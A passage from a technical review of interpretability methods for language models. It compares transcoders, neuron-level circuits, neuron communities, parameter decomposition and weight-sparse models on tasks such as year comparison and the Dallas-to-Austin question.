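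A similar difference appeared in graphs of several dozen prompts for Gemma-2-2B. With PLTs, the layers contributed about equally to the top prediction, whereas with the CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers.

A faithful CLT should show some of this shift. If seven layers amplify "Copenhagen", a CLT should represent them all with an early feature. The Gemma comparison also used transcoders trained by different teams, so they differed in more than the number of layers each feature writes to. The shift may not be universal either. The joint review reports that training generally allocated more features to later layers, with a sharp drop in the last few. An early shift is therefore a good reason to look for skipped steps, but it doesn't prove that there are any.

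### Greater-than in GPT-2

Different decompositions can be compared with a known mechanism on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research on GPT-2 small found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones, and that together perform a general comparison. Dunefsky and colleagues also studied the task using per-layer transcoders and found features that promote later years.

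Goodfire traced it with a CLT of about 590,000 features. They drew a grid for each important feature, showing how much it promoted each possible end year for each starting year. A feature that compared numbers would have a boundary that moved with the starting year. Several of the CLT's features had a different pattern:

| What the feature responds to | What it promotes |
|---|---|
| many starting years | large numbers, especially above 60 |
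| only the starting year 1711 | numbers near 11 |
| starting years before 1727 | small numbers, often the wrong answer |
| odd starting years | even numbers |
| some starting years that end in 1 | numbers that end in 2 |

The feature in the first row had the strongest connection to the answer 18, but it doesn't depend on the comparison, since it promotes 62 even when the war starts in 1790. The feature for 1711 fires before many numbers under 30 in normal text, so "1711" would be too narrow a label, even though the feature looks like an entry in a lookup table.

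The feature that promotes even numbers also fires on the "and" in "pros and cons" and the "or" in "right or wrong". Goodfire suggest that it represents opposition in general, with odd and even as one example. Alternatively, the feature might be polysemantic, and people might be reading the shared theme into it afterwards.

Late CLT features and late neurons both promote suitable years, but the CLT features are narrower and stranger. Part of this difference may come from the method. Goodfire chose its features from one prompt, whereas the earlier research combined many prompts, which could have filtered out distractions. Goodfire's grids also show only what each feature contributes by itself, and narrow features could together produce a proper comparison.

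### Circuits made of neurons

If transcoders can add steps that aren't in the model, using the model's own neurons would be safer. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did much worse than either kind of transcoder on all their measures. However, they kept the neurons with the strongest activity, and Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues did not report a test of the same tracing method with neurons in place of features.

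Arora and colleagues ranked neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by their effect on the answer. Their main test was subject-verb agreement, in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does", not "do". To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activity and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained.

One study found that, with its attribution method, circuits of MLP neurons were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores. Earlier comparisons had often used the MLP's output, where each number mixes contributions from all the neurons. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from those outputs.

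The comparison was with SAEs, though, not transcoders. The connections were also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to keep just over 80% of the model's preference. The paths between important neurons may therefore be hard to read even when the neurons themselves are easy to find.

They also traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the model. The method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups that match those in Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed "Texas", the model named other state capitals.

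The neurons match their groups' names only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words that end in "un". No single neuron seems to represent Dallas, so the model may recognise the city from a combination of broader neurons, just as the two mixed features identified Michael Jordan only when both fired.

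But a single neuron can have a clear effect. Arora and colleagues took the most influential "say a capital" neuron and changed its activity on 50 questions about different cities. In most cases, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, e.g. from "Austin" to "Texas".

The Texas step has therefore appeared in Haiku with a CLT, in Gemma with transcoders, and in Llama without transcoders. These are different models, so the results don't prove that every part of Haiku's graph is right. But such different methods are unlikely to all produce the same step as an artifact.

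### Neurons that work together

Arora and colleagues chose the tasks they studied, and those tasks may suit neurons especially well. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. For each of 10 million prompts, they recorded the neurons with the largest estimated effect on Llama-3.1-8B's next token, then grouped neurons that were important together unusually often.

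They then tested these "communities" on new prompts. A community passed only if removing it changed the prediction a lot, and keeping it while switching off almost all the other MLP neurons in the same layers left the prediction nearly unchanged. They also checked that those layers mattered for the prediction.

In one community, six neurons in six layers promote, after "an", words that start with a vowel. Removing them gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four others that are important on many kinds of prompt, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median of 0.053.

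Removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect, even though the strongest could produce most of their combined effect alone. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". The six neurons could be an example of cross-layer superposition in the model itself, in which case it would be correct for a CLT to combine them. Confirming this would require checking whether they write in the same direction and whether the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

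Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. So neither merging layers, as CLTs tend to do, nor keeping them separate, as PLTs tend to do, can be right for every community.

Communities of at most 128 neurons passed the tests on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. To pass, a community only has to account for what at least one layer contributes. On 3.3% of prompts, a single community accounted for at least twelve layers. Most communities handle simple patterns, such as common phrases or suppressing a particular word, and only 3.7% retrieve facts or compute something.

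The other 90% of prompts may not need transcoders, because the method has two limitations. It analyzes only the last token of the prompt, so it misses communities whose neurons act at different positions. It also assigns each neuron to just one community at each level of detail, although a neuron may have several functions.

### Are neurons too polysemantic to use?

The usual argument for transcoders is that neurons respond to too many unrelated things. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by measuring how easily the texts that activate one unit can be told apart from the texts that activate others. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the texts that activated each unit most strongly, but clearly worse on a wider range of activations. So neurons are polysemantic, but mostly when they fire weakly. Ameisen and colleagues also found that neurons become easier to interpret the more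 strongly they fire.

Many transcoder features also nearly duplicate single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if both its encoder and decoder vectors closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of the models they tested, such features accounted for over half of all feature activity. For all but one of the transcoders, they also made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of attribution graphs. They were much rarer in early layers.

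Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders from different random starting points on one layer of Gemma 3 4B to see which features depend on chance. More than 90% of neuron features reappeared. Neuron features made up about three quarters of all reappearing features when the transcoder had 32,000 features, and about half when it had a million. The researchers conclude that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP. This seems slightly too strong, since thousands of other features also reappeared in the largest transcoder.

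Transcoder features detected specific phrases better than neurons did. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked whether each one's strongest activation was on that phrase. This was true for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. So a phrase can have its own transcoder feature even if the model has no neuron for it.

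This suggests checking whether a feature that looks like an entry in a lookup table matches a single neuron. If it does, the model has a unit that responds to that combination and writes that result. If it doesn't, the model may spread the entry over several neurons, or the entry may be an artifact of the transcoder.

### Changing the unit of analysis

Each transcoder feature, like each neuron, always writes in one fixed direction. The units in a sparse mixture of linear transforms are more flexible. When a unit is on, it multiplies its input by a small matrix, so the direction it writes in depends on the input.

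This could help with numbers represented on circles. A lookup table for adding last digits needs 100 entries. But adding a number that ends in 9 turns the circle by the same angle whatever the other number is, so ten units that each perform one rotation could replace the table. Training a mixture might not produce such units, though. The joint review lists the advantages and disadvantages of these mixtures compared with transcoders as an open question.

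Parameter decomposition divides up the model's weights instead of its activity. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} .$$

Each piece reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes one direction, $U_c$. An extra term makes up the difference between the sum of the pieces and the model's real weights. The pieces are trained so that only a few are needed on any one input. Removing any combination of the others should then leave the output unchanged, and an adversary searches for the combinations that change it most.

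Decomposing the weights makes it harder to skip a step of the model's computation. In the XOR network, a CLT could write the final answer from the first layer, but pieces of the first layer's weights can't, because that layer never writes the final answer. The method also works on attention, where Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces that had specific roles and were spread over several heads.

They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method achieved a better balance between sparsity and accuracy than CLTs and PLTs under standard training, with similarly interpretable units and less feature splitting. They also edited some of the pieces by hand, which changed the model's predictions as intended. The results are promising, but the model is tiny compared with Haiku, and no one has yet shown that the method can settle a case like the Dallas shortcut.

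Another option is to train a model that is easier to trace. *Weight-sparse* models have most of their weights set to zero, so each neuron has few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing the circuits badly damaged task performance, so the models relied on them.

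*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights. It also cites a critique titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. A small circuit can perform a task by itself but do it differently from the full model. For example, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in one small network that could each compute XOR.

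The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. They had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. So training can make neurons much less polysemantic, at least in a small model trained only on children's stories.

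Neither kind of sparse model directly explains an existing model like Haiku. "Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" connects a sparse model to an ordinary one with "bridges", linear maps that translate between their layers. The sparse model and the bridges are trained together so that a mixture of layers from both models still predicts text well. But the sparse model is another substitute for the original, and it could also produce the right output through a different computation.
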